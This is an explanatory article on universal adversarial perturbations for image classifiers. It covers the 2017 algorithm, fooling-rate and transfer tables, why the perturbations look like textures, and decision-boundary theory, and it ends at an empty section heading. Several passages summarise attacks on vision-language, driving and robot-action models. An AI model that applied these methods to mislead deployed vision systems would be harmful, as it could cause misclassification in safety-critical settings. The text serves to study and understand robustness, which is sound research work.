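# Why universal adversarial perturbations look like textures and shapes

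## Universal perturbations and the puzzle of their appearance

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single faint image that, when added to almost any photograph, changes the label an image classifier gives it. People usually can't see the difference between the original photograph and the altered one. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea and an algorithm for computing these images. The paper appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2017.

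The algorithm is designed only to change labels, but the images it produces have visible structure. With the contrast turned up, they show stripes, spots, swirls and sometimes recognizable shapes, rather than something like television static. *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* (2020) likens one family of these images to the stripes and spots that form in nature from a uniform starting state.

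We need to explain both why a single small change can mislead a network on thousands of unrelated photographs and why that change looks like a texture, when plain noise would meet the same size limit.

### Image classifiers and single-image perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, so the classifier receives 150,528 numbers. It computes one score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest logit as the label. Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

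The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which both receive equal scores. A perturbation changes the label when it moves the image across such a boundary. An attacker finds a short way across by using the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each pixel value increases.

The simplest case has two classes and a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the label. The boundary is then flat, and the shortest route to it runs along the weight vector w:

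r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For a two-pixel image with w = (3, 4) and a score of 5, the formula gives r = (−0.6, −0.8). This step has length 1, and no shorter step reaches the boundary.

Real networks have curved boundaries and many classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, handled them by repeating the linear step. Their method treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the rival class with the nearest boundary, moves the image to that boundary, and recomputes the gradients there. It stops once the label changes, and a final overshoot of 2% ensures that the image crosses the boundary.

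DeepFool produces a single-image perturbation, a small change computed to fool the classifier on one particular picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first showed that such changes exist for deep networks. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after each had been given its own faint perturbation. An attacker using this approach has to solve a new optimisation problem for every picture, but can compute a UAP once and add it to each of them.

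### How the 2017 algorithm works

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and v for the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask for a v that meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ. The size of v stays within a norm budget, ξ.
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ. For an image drawn at random from natural photographs, the label changes with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, for instance, v must change the label on 80% of images.

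The second condition counts every photograph whose label changes, including those the network had already mislabelled. Neither condition specifies how the values of v are arranged spatially.

The algorithm builds v up from nothing, using a sample of 10,000 training photographs, about ten per class:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next photograph, add the current v, and check the label. If it has already changed, go on to the next photograph.
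3. If it has not, run DeepFool from the perturbed photograph to find the smallest extra change that fools the network there.
4. Add that extra change to v.
5. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest vector inside the budget. Under a per-pixel limit of 10, this clips every value above 10 to 10 and every value below −10 to −10. Under a limit on total length, it shrinks the whole of v.
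6. Pass through the sample again and again, and stop when v fools the desired share of it.

Several passes are necessary because each addition or projection can stop v from fooling the network on an earlier photograph. The final v is a compromise among thousands of single-image perturbations. It is not the smallest possible UAP, and a different order of photographs leads to a different v.

Many later methods adjust v by gradient steps that raise the average classification loss over small batches of images, instead of accumulating it image by image. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common approach since about 2020. This objective has no term for patterns either.

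### Norm budgets and the first fooling rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used two limits on the size of v. The l-infinity limit lets each pixel value change by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels, or roughly 4%. The l2 limit caps the total length of v at 2,000, which is roughly 4% of the length of an average ImageNet photograph (about 50,000). Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, a length of 2,000 changes each value by about five levels, but the l2 limit also lets some pixels change more if others change less.

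A UAP is roughly fifteen to twenty times longer than a perturbation computed for a single image. DeepFool fooled two ImageNet networks with single-image perturbations that averaged only 0.2% to 0.3% of the image's length.

The usual score for a UAP is its fooling rate, which Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, define as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes after perturbation. The first results, on 50,000 photographs that had played no part in computing v, were these:

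| Network | Fooling rate, per-pixel budget of 10 | Fooling rate, total length of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Later work has surpassed these numbers. At the same per-pixel budget, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 95.92% over five convolutional networks, compared with 82.46% for the original algorithm.

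Newer kinds of model are also vulnerable to UAPs. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed UAPs for CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with their captions, at a slightly larger budget of 12 levels per pixel. Their strongest UAPs reduced the ImageNet accuracy of nine encoders by an average of 63.4%, although the attack had not used any of the nine. This is a relative loss of accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable to the fooling rates above. Many of their perturbations resemble buildings with text-like fragments in between, so the question of why UAPs look the way they do also applies to these newer models.

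In the original experiments, a UAP of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the photographs, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector would have to be about ten times as long to fool the classifier on a typical photograph. The size of the perturbation therefore doesn't explain the difference. But a UAP is both fitted to the classifier and structured, and a random vector is neither, so this comparison can't show whether the visible pattern is responsible.

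### What "structured" means

The word needs a definition that does not depend on visual judgment. It can be defined by how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated and how the image's energy is distributed across spatial frequencies.

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across a given distance. Take two rows of eight pixels:

- Broad row: 10, 10, 10, 10, −10, −10, −10, −10
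- Fine row: 10, −10, 10, −10, 10, −10, 10, −10

The broad row goes through one cycle and the fine row through four, the most that eight pixels can hold. Any image is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies and orientations, and the energy at a frequency is the squared strength of the waves there. In the broad row, about 85% of the energy is at one cycle. The rest is at three, because the row has sharp edges where a pure wave would have smooth slopes. In the fine row, all the energy is at four cycles. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in both rows. Six of the seven neighbouring pairs are equal in the broad row, and every pair is opposite in the fine row.

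White noise has no structure. Each pixel's value is independent of the others, and the energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. *A Review Paper* (2015), a survey of noise in digital images, describes this even spread as a constant power spectrum. A perturbation is more structured the more its neighbouring pixels are correlated and the more its energy is concentrated in a few frequencies.

The two measurements contain the same information. As *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) sets out, the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation between pixels at each separation, so each can be computed from the other. *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) works through a case that matters for photographs, in which correlation falls with distance as a power law and energy therefore falls with frequency as a power law.

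Photographs are highly structured by this standard. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) says that similarity between pixels declines with distance in virtually the same way across natural images, and *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the finding back to 1987. Most of a photograph's energy lies in broad shading, at low frequencies. Universal perturbations can be structured in other ways. *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) found three kinds of pattern in them: flat coloured regions at low frequencies, intense lines at middle frequencies and dense textures at high frequencies.

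Neither measurement detects shapes. A power spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its crests fall, and a recognisable outline depends on the crests of different waves lining up. Two images can therefore have the same spectrum even if only one contains a bird. Evidence that a UAP is not noise is not enough to show that it contains a bird.

Authors rescale universal perturbations for publication because patterns limited to ten levels out of 255 would barely show in print. Stretching a range of −10 to 10 over the full brightness scale multiplies the contrast by almost 13. This makes a perturbation far more conspicuous than it is in use, but it does not create the pattern, because multiplying every value by the same factor does not change correlations or shares of energy.

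Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They computed universal and single-image perturbations with the same optimisation method and the same limit on length, then magnified both. All were targeted perturbations, which aim at one chosen class. A person could make out the target class in patches of the universal perturbations, while the single-image ones remained incomprehensible. The visible pattern therefore has something to do with requiring one perturbation to work on many images. The comparison was judged by eye, and the main experiments used one network design and ten broad classes, so it is not a sound basis for stronger conclusions.

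Most of the networks in these experiments consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small set of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. With the filter (−1, 1), the row 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 becomes 0, 0, 4, 0, 0. The 4 marks the step from 5 to 9, and the zeros mark the flat stretches. If the step moves one pixel to the right, the 4 moves with it, because the weights are the same at every position.

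The same filter turns the broad row above into a single −20 among zeros. The fine row gives 20 or −20 at all seven positions. Both rows have the same size under either norm budget, but the filter responds far more to the fine row.

### Why existence and appearance need separate answers

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) answers the first question almost completely for linear models. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the perturbation that raises a linear score most changes each pixel by ε times the sign of its weight. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Because neither the perturbation nor the increase depends on the image, the same perturbation is best for every image. Its effect grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel's change stays small.

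Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. They shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, using one fixed pattern for all images of one digit and its negative for the other, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This fully explains why one pattern works on many images, but not what the pattern should look like. They remark that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s.

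A thought experiment makes the separation clearer. We apply one random rearrangement of pixel positions to every photograph, and add a step that reverses the rearrangement before the image reaches the network. The combined system gives every scrambled photograph the label that the original network gave to the intact one. A UAP scrambled in the same way has the same norm, fools the combined system at exactly the rate the original UAP fooled the original network, and sends images to the same dominant labels (the few classes in which most fooled images end up). But neighbouring pixels in the scrambled UAP are no longer related, so it looks like noise apart from its average brightness.

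UAPs still exist in this system, but their visible structure is gone. Rearranging pixels changes no lengths or angles in the space of images, so any explanation of fooling that uses only those applies equally to both versions. One such explanation, proposed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is that the decision boundary has correlated directions around different photographs. This may be why UAPs exist, but it cannot on its own explain their stripes.

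The same reason rules out the 2017 algorithm as the source of the stripes. DeepFool's smallest step, the addition and the projection all treat the pixel values as a list and ignore which pixels are neighbours. If the algorithm were run on the scrambled system, with the photographs in the same order, it would return the scrambled UAP.

The original paper reports five UAPs for GoogLeNet, computed from the same photographs in five different orders. They looked similar, yet the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. Patterns can look alike and still have a low inner product. For example, shifting the broad row by two pixels, wrapping the end round to the start, gives a row that looks like the same stripe but whose inner product with the original is exactly zero. An explanation therefore has to account for a kind of pattern that recurs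 from run to run, rather than a particular image.

Any explanation of how the perturbations look must therefore include something that depends on which pixels are neighbours. For the networks of 2016, there were at least two such factors: convolution, which combines adjacent pixels with the same weights across the whole image, and the training photographs, which contain correlated pixels and recurring shapes.

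## What the patterns look like across attacks, networks and datasets

The structure could come from convolution, the training photographs or both. A simple way to compare these sources is to change one ingredient of the attack and examine the new UAP it produces. Different groups have varied the network, the photographs, the norm budget, the goal of the attack and the loss function (the quantity that the optimisation increases or decreases).

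### Repeated runs on one network

The least disruptive change is to shuffle the photographs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did to obtain five similar-looking perturbations for GoogLeNet. The normalised inner product of any two of these perturbations is at most 0.1. This number is the cosine of the angle between them, so they are at least 84 degrees apart.

A ceiling of 0.1 on the cosine allows far more overlap than independent noise would have. Two independent white-noise images of 150,528 values typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.003. If each of the five perturbations were a random mixture of the same 400 mutually perpendicular patterns, the typical cosine would be 1/√400, or 0.05. That is still under the ceiling, even though all five would draw on less than 0.3% of the available dimensions.

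So a shared stock of a few hundred patterns could produce perturbations that look related but are nearly perpendicular. The calculation shows only that these two observations are compatible. Finding out whether networks have such a stock would require measuring the decision boundary.

### Different networks, and how well perturbations transfer

The kind of pattern depends on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show perturbations for several ImageNet networks at the same per-pixel budget, and the patterns look different. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020) makes the same observation about object recognition and extends it to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel.

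A perturbation computed for one network also fools others. In this table from the 2017 experiments, each row is a perturbation, each column is a network it was tested on, and the entries are fooling rates when pixels can change by at most 10.

| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
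| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

VGG-19's perturbation fools every other network on at least 53% of the photographs, and no transfer rate in the table is below 39%. Random vectors fooled CaffeNet at a rate of 10%, but this is only a rough comparison because those vectors had a length of 2,000, while a perturbation that changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, 10, has a length of about 3,900.

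The four highest transfer rates, from 71.8% to 74.0%, are all between closely related networks. Two are between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in their number of layers, and two are between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which both have eight layers and a similar design.

Similarity between patterns can't explain the whole table, because two patterns resemble each other equally in both directions, while transfer rates differ by direction. VGG-16's perturbation fools VGG-F on 63.4% of photographs, but VGG-F's perturbation fools VGG-16 on only 42.1%. Part of the gap may be because VGG-F is easier to fool. The five perturbations from other networks fool it on 59% of photographs on average, compared with 48% for VGG-16.

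Transfer also depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) kept the source network (ResNet-50) and the photographs fixed and changed only the loss. With the loss that transferred best, the perturbation fooled four other networks on 71% of photographs on average, compared with 35% for the loss that transferred worst. A high transfer rate is therefore not a direct measure of how similar two networks are.

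### The loss function and the photographs used in the attack

The same evaluation has the most systematic visual comparison of losses. Weng and colleagues attacked VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with six untargeted losses, using 20,000 photographs and a per-pixel limit of 10 each time, and the losses produced visibly different patterns. One loss raises the activity of the convolutional layers. The cosine loss turns the vector of logits away from the vector for the clean photograph, and the margin loss pushes the original class's logit below the highest logit of any other class. The other three are variants of cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

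The experimenters then replaced the ImageNet photographs with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With the same loss, the two datasets gave very similar patterns. The networks were trained on ImageNet in both cases, so only the photographs used to make the perturbations changed.

Fooling rates were mostly similar too. Averaged over the three networks, the fooling rate with the cosine loss was 96.1% using ImageNet photographs and 95.6% using COCO. But with the margin loss it fell from 88.3% using ImageNet to 77.5% using COCO, so perturbations that look much the same can still differ noticeably in strength.

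This experiment is decent evidence that a UAP's appearance doesn't come from the particular photographs used in the attack. It is weaker evidence that photographs don't matter at all, because COCO and ImageNet pictures both show familiar objects in ordinary scenes, and both should have most of their energy at low frequencies, as photographs usually do. The experiment would have been more informative if the second dataset had lacked those properties.

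Fast Feature Fool, a method that Weng and colleagues review, is a stricter test of what the network contributes to the patterns because it uses no photographs. It gives the network only the perturbation and raises the average activity of every convolutional layer. In their visual comparison, however, Weng and colleagues used a version of this loss in which the network also received photographs, so the resulting pictures don't show the network's contribution alone.

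Other methods that avoid the original training data add some structure of their own. One adds a preference for texture to its objective. Another replaces the photographs with artificial jigsaw images that are smooth over short distances and contain a mix of frequencies. Texture in the output of these methods can't be attributed to the network alone, because the designers built some of it into the method.

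Weng and colleagues also noticed that the texture in their untargeted perturbations is fairly uniform in the middle and more object-like towards the borders. They suggest this is because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle. Another possible explanation is that convolutional networks commonly pad the edges of the image with zeros, which also makes the borders unusual. An attack on photographs with off-centre objects would help to separate the two explanations.

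They also trained generators, which are networks that produce a different perturbation for each photograph. The output differed between flat and textured areas of the photograph. These perturbations aren't UAPs in the strict sense, because only the generator stays the same across photographs.

### The photographs the network learned from

Among the visual comparisons, *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* comes closest to showing how the patterns change when the classifier is trained on different photographs. The researchers trained four network designs on each of six texture datasets and attacked the resulting 24 classifiers with five methods, all at a per-pixel budget of 10. They show the perturbations for one of the four designs, across all six datasets and all five methods.

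Most of these perturbations are dense textures, but those for GTOS, a dataset of outdoor ground surfaces, include coloured spots and strips and are easier to see when added to a picture.

The network also varied between datasets. Four of the datasets used a 50-layer ResNet as the starting network, while GTOS and a dataset called KTH used an 18-layer one. The two versions differed in their first layer too, which acts directly on pixels. The 50-layer version had three small filters in succession instead of the standard single large one.

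The KTH and GTOS classifiers started from the same 18-layer network, and the most effective attack on each dataset fooled them at a similar average rate (78% for KTH and 76% for GTOS). But the experimenters single out only GTOS for its coloured spots and strips. The training data is therefore a more plausible cause of the difference than the starting network or the strength of the attack, although this evidence comes from only one pair of datasets.

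All 24 classifiers started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may be why dense texture is so common in their UAPs. A network trained from scratch on ground surfaces might have produced a more distinctive UAP.

Together with the COCO result, this suggests that training photographs influence a UAP mainly through what the network has learned from them. Changing the photographs used for the attack made little visible difference when the network stayed the same, while training the network on new photographs sometimes changed the pattern clearly. The comparison is imperfect, however, because ground surfaces differ from ImageNet much more than COCO does.

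### Targeted perturbations and object-like parts

Recognisable parts appear most often when the attacker chooses a target class in advance. Park and colleagues first made targeted perturbations for ten broad classes, then for a network trained on the full ImageNet dataset and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Many of the ImageNet perturbations have features that a person can connect with the target class.

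The experimenters chose to display the ImageNet classes with the most striking perturbations, so these examples don't show how common class-like features are across all 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation sometimes failed for "bird" and "cat", and the failed perturbations had no recognisable content. This fits the idea that class-like features help a perturbation reach its target, but the features might also be missing because the optimisation stopped at a poor solution.

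Park and colleagues also switched the network design to VGG and the budget from a limit on total length to a limit per pixel. They present the results as evidence that the effect is general. This is one of the few visual comparisons of the two budgets, and there is reason to expect them to produce somewhat different patterns. In the two-pixel linear example with weights (3, 4), the best perturbation under a length limit changes the pixels in the ratio 3 to 4, while the best one under a per-pixel limit changes both by the full allowance. A per-pixel budget therefore tends to preserve the sign of each pixel's change but lose the relative sizes of the changes. This can leave outlines intact but is likely to degrade gentle shading.

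Weng and colleagues aimed perturbations at the class "goose" with three different losses, and the patterns were very similar. Fine detail associated with the target appeared mostly near the borders. All three targeted losses reward a high score for the same class, so the similarity doesn't establish that the loss is irrelevant once the target is fixed. The six untargeted losses differ more in what they reward.

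A numerical check supports the visual impression of similarity. The experimenters gave the goose perturbations to a separate network, DenseNet-121, and correlated the logits it returned. The correlations were about 0.9 between perturbations computed for the same source network with different losses, and much lower between perturbations from different source networks. These correlations measure how similarly DenseNet-121 responds to the perturbations, not how similar their pixels are.

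Transfer tests on eight target classes raise doubt about how goose-like such patterns are. With the margin loss, targeted perturbations made on VGG-19 sent 79% of photographs to the chosen class on that network. On DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, they sent only 0.3% to 1.2% of photographs to that class, though they changed 36% to 45% of the labels. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 reached the target class more often, with 18% of photographs on DenseNet-121 and 14% on ResNet-18, but under 3% on GoogLeNet.

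Other networks trained on the same classes recognise the target in a targeted UAP less often than they should if the UAP were simply a faint picture of it. Much of what makes a network predict the target class seems to be specific to that network, even where a person can see something familiar in the pattern. Later experiments test the role of class features more directly, including whether they are in small local regions.

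Segmentation gives the attacker a more detailed goal, a whole map of classes. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes perturbations that make a network return the same chosen map for many different street scenes. Their local structure resembles the scene in that map, so the pattern follows the map's layout, which a uniform texture could not do.

### Transformers and vision-language models

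Most of these comparisons used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, introduced around 2020, instead start by dividing the picture into squares, commonly 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels for a 224-by-224 picture. They use the same weights to convert each square into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then combines information across the squares. MLP-Mixer, a related design from 2021, divides the picture the same way but combines information across the squares with ordinary fully connected layers.

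Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, report a tile pattern in the UAPs of both Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, and attribute it to the way these networks cut the image into squares. The explanation is plausible because the first step applies the same weights anew to each square, so nothing at that step encourages a pattern to continue smoothly from one square into the next.

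A toy experiment in the same paper gives a better-controlled comparison. The experimenters trained three small networks, each with 4.6 to 4.9 million weights, on just two pictures, one of a vertical black stripe on grey and the other of a horizontal one. They then computed a single-image perturbation for each network.

- The convolutional network's perturbation contained stripes repeated across the whole picture.
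- The fully connected network's perturbation had mainly one stripe, in the centre, where the stripes had been during training.
- The transformer's perturbation consisted of square patches.

In the first two cases the stripe ran in the direction of the opposite class. The training pictures supplied the motif, and the design of the network determined where it appeared. A convolutional filter responds to a stripe anywhere in the image, so a stripe anywhere can help change the label. The fully connected network has separate weights for every position and was trained on stripes only in the centre.

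This is good evidence that network design affects layout, because the pictures and the attack stayed the same. But it doesn't directly explain UAPs, because the perturbations were for single images and two training pictures are very different from a collection of photographs. Benz and colleagues describe the link between the repeated stripes and the convolutional network's vulnerability as vague.

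The CLIP perturbations of Huang and colleagues contain building-like shapes and text-like fragments, and look even less like the textures of 2017. The attack is untargeted, so the researchers did not specify buildings. It uses no class labels and instead makes the list of numbers that an encoder returns for the perturbed photograph as different as possible from the list for the original.

The encoders in this case were trained on captioned images, mostly collected from the web. The largest version of the attack used 64 encoders, and the smallest used 16, divided evenly among two convolutional and two transformer designs. Because several factors changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much the letter-like marks are due to writing in web images, the new loss, the slightly larger budget, or the need to mislead many encoders at once.

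Newer attacks on complete vision-language models, which answer in words, often leave no whole-image pattern to compare. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 with a universal perturbation restricted to a frame six pixels wide or to four small squares in the corners. The attacker chose a different answer for each kind of picture. A single frame made Qwen return the chosen answer in 93% of tests with two kinds of picture and in 66% with five.

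A border that narrow has no room for a large swirl or broad shading across the picture. So one fixed perturbation can control a model's output on many images without the striking structures of the 2017 UAPs. But the frame isn't a faint addition to every pixel, so its success doesn't show that a faint UAP could work without those structures.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) also used conspicuous patches, placed on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Patches made for one of three driving models kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness on the others. These rates are relative to the patches' success on the model they were made for, so they aren't comparable to the fooling rates in the table above. Transfer was stronger between models with CLIP-based vision encoders, which resembles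 the pattern among the VGG networks of 2017.

In two other attacks from 2026, the designers chose the texture themselves. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tiles a small patch of texture across the whole picture, so the repetition is not evidence of what an unrestricted optimisation would find.

*TRAP* (2026) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It adds a term to the loss that compares the adversarial patch with a written description, such as "a realistic flower":

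L = 1 − z_patch · z_text

Here z_patch and z_text are the lists of numbers that CLIP returns for the patch and the description, each scaled to length 1. The term is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. This term and a second one that favours smoothness give patches that look like flowers or trees. A flower in such a patch is therefore primarily evidence about the loss, and only secondarily about the model.

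In newer models, perturbations are still structured when the attack covers the whole image and leaves the pattern free, but the structure takes different forms. Perturbations for patch-based networks contain tiles, and those from the CLIP attack contain shapes like buildings and letters. Attacks that use a frame or a prescribed texture can't show whether the structure persists.

### Limits of visual comparison

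The people who describe these patterns usually also computed them, and words such as "object-like" have no fixed threshold. In a better test, viewers who don't know the target class would try to name it from the perturbation. The test would also include every class, or a random sample, instead of the most striking cases.

How a perturbation is prepared for display can also affect how it looks. Uniform rescaling is harmless, but Park and colleagues first clipped values more than three standard deviations from zero. Clipping changes few pixels in most images, but it flattens the strongest values, so two perturbations prepared in different ways may look less alike than they are.

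Changing "the network" is also a very coarse intervention. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 differ in depth, filter sizes, shortcut connections and training details, so a difference between their UAPs doesn't identify the cause. Derivations from convolution make narrower predictions, for instance that patterns should grow with layer depth, and frequency experiments can restrict a perturbation to chosen bands. Visual comparison is most useful for saying what these more precise approaches have to explain:

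- Repeated runs on GoogLeNet give the same kind of pattern but nearly perpendicular images.
- The kind of pattern differs between networks, yet perturbations transfer at 39% to 74% in the 2017 tests, and not equally in both directions.
- Untargeted patterns change with the loss. They change little when COCO replaces ImageNet in the attack.
- Networks trained on different pictures can have different patterns, as the coloured spots and strips for GTOS suggest.
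- Targeted perturbations can contain parts that people associate with the chosen class, but the chosen class often fails to carry over to other networks.
- Position can matter. Weng and colleagues found more object-like texture near the borders, and segmentation perturbations follow the layout of their target scene.
- Tiles appear in networks that cut pictures into squares, and building-like and letter-like shapes appear in untargeted attacks on CLIP.

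## Measurements of the decision boundary

Measurements of the decision boundary can show whether a network has a limited set of directions that mislead it on many photographs, which visual comparison could not establish. Researchers find the shortest path across the boundary from each photograph and compare the paths.

### Normal vectors and their singular values

The smallest change to an image that fools the network is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If a sphere around the image in the space of pixel values grows until it first touches the boundary, the smallest change is the radius to the point of contact. The sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane at that point, and a sphere's radius is perpendicular to its tangent plane. This is why the shortest step in the two-pixel example ran along the weight vector.

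A vector perpendicular to a surface is a normal. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest fooling perturbation r(x) for many validation photographs on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and used them as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖, …, r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

A singular value decomposition of N finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the columns' total squared length each accounts for. That amount is the square of the direction's singular value. For example, the normals (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and squared singular values of 1.8 and 0.2, so one direction accounts for 90% of the total. For two perpendicular unit normals, both squared singular values would be 1. In a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line, so N has a single nonzero singular value.

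The singular values of a matrix of normals to CaffeNet's decision boundary fall much faster than those of a matrix of random unit vectors. Normals from different photographs therefore occupy far fewer dimensions than the image space has.

This decay isn't enough to show a shared weakness. Smooth images occupy relatively few dimensions, so normals that had nothing in common except smoothness would too. In a second, more informative test, the experimenters drew a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to photographs that had not been used in the decomposition.

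| Perturbation of length 2,000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random vector, unrestricted | 10% |
| Random vector from the top 100 directions | nearly 38% |
| Optimised UAP | 85% |

The test did not include a random vector of matching smoothness, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 10% to 38% would come from smoothness alone. But it shows that a few directions found on one set of photographs are unusually effective on another.

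A rough calculation helps to interpret the 38%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical photograph. A random vector's component along any one normal is about 1/388 of its length in 150,528 dimensions, and about 1/10 in 100 dimensions. If the 100 directions fully contained every normal, a length of about 515 would be enough. The vectors in the test were four times that long.

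The restricted random vectors fooled the network on only 38% of photographs, probably because a random vector is as likely to point away from the nearest boundary as towards it. A calculation that assumes one flat boundary per photograph gives a fooling rate of about 40%. The agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation gives almost zero for unrestricted random vectors, which actually fooled 10%. Some photographs must be much closer to a boundary than is typical, and each photograph has boundaries with many classes.

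The optimised UAP does better because the algorithm searches for a good direction instead of drawing one at random. A small shared subspace would also explain why the algorithm needs so few photographs. With only 500, one for every two classes, it produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

### A theorem for flat boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the CaffeNet observation into a theorem. They measure every length in units of the distance to the boundary, so that ‖r(x)‖ = 1 for all images, and make two assumptions:

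- The normals lie close to a subspace of m dimensions. At least a fraction 1 − ξ of each normal's length falls inside it. Here ξ is an approximation error, not the norm budget that the same letter stood for earlier.
- Near each image, the boundary is no further out than a flat one would be. Any v whose part along r(x) has length 1 or more changes the label when added to the image or when subtracted from it.

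Then there is a vector v, no longer than

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

for which x + v or x − v receives a new label on at least a share 1 − δ of images. The e is the constant 2.718. The theorem is about a universal direction rather than a UAP, because the sign may differ from image to image. In a balanced two-class linear problem, adding v can fool only one of the classes, and the other needs −v.

The proof runs as follows:

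1. Draw v at random from the vectors of length ρ in the subspace.
2. The part of v along a given normal is typically about ρ/√m. With the chosen ρ, it falls short of the boundary with probability at most δ.
3. A random v therefore succeeds, with one sign or the other, on at least 1 − δ of images on average.
4. At least one v must do as well as the average.

In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normal to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their weight vectors, and all these differences lie in a space of 999 dimensions. With m = 999, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is √(2.718 × 999)/0.2, or about 261 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise has to be about √d times that distance, which is 388 times for d = 150,528, so the bound guarantees only a small improvement over noise.

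The comparison makes the theorem look weaker than the underlying argument, because the figure of 261 includes an 80% success requirement and the figure of 388 doesn't. If we approximate the random components by a normal distribution and require 80% success in both cases, a random vector needs a length of about 125 in the subspace and about 1,530 in the whole space. Restricting the vector to the subspace therefore makes the perturbation about twelve times shorter.

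Even 125 is far above what experiments show, since UAPs are only fifteen to twenty times longer than single-image perturbations. The theorem would guarantee a length of about 20 at δ = 0.2 only if the normals lay in roughly six dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that m is typically larger than the number of classes for deep networks, and conclude that the flat model explains only part of the vulnerability. The theorem is an upper bound, so it allows shorter perturbations but gives no reason to expect them.

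### A theorem for curved boundaries

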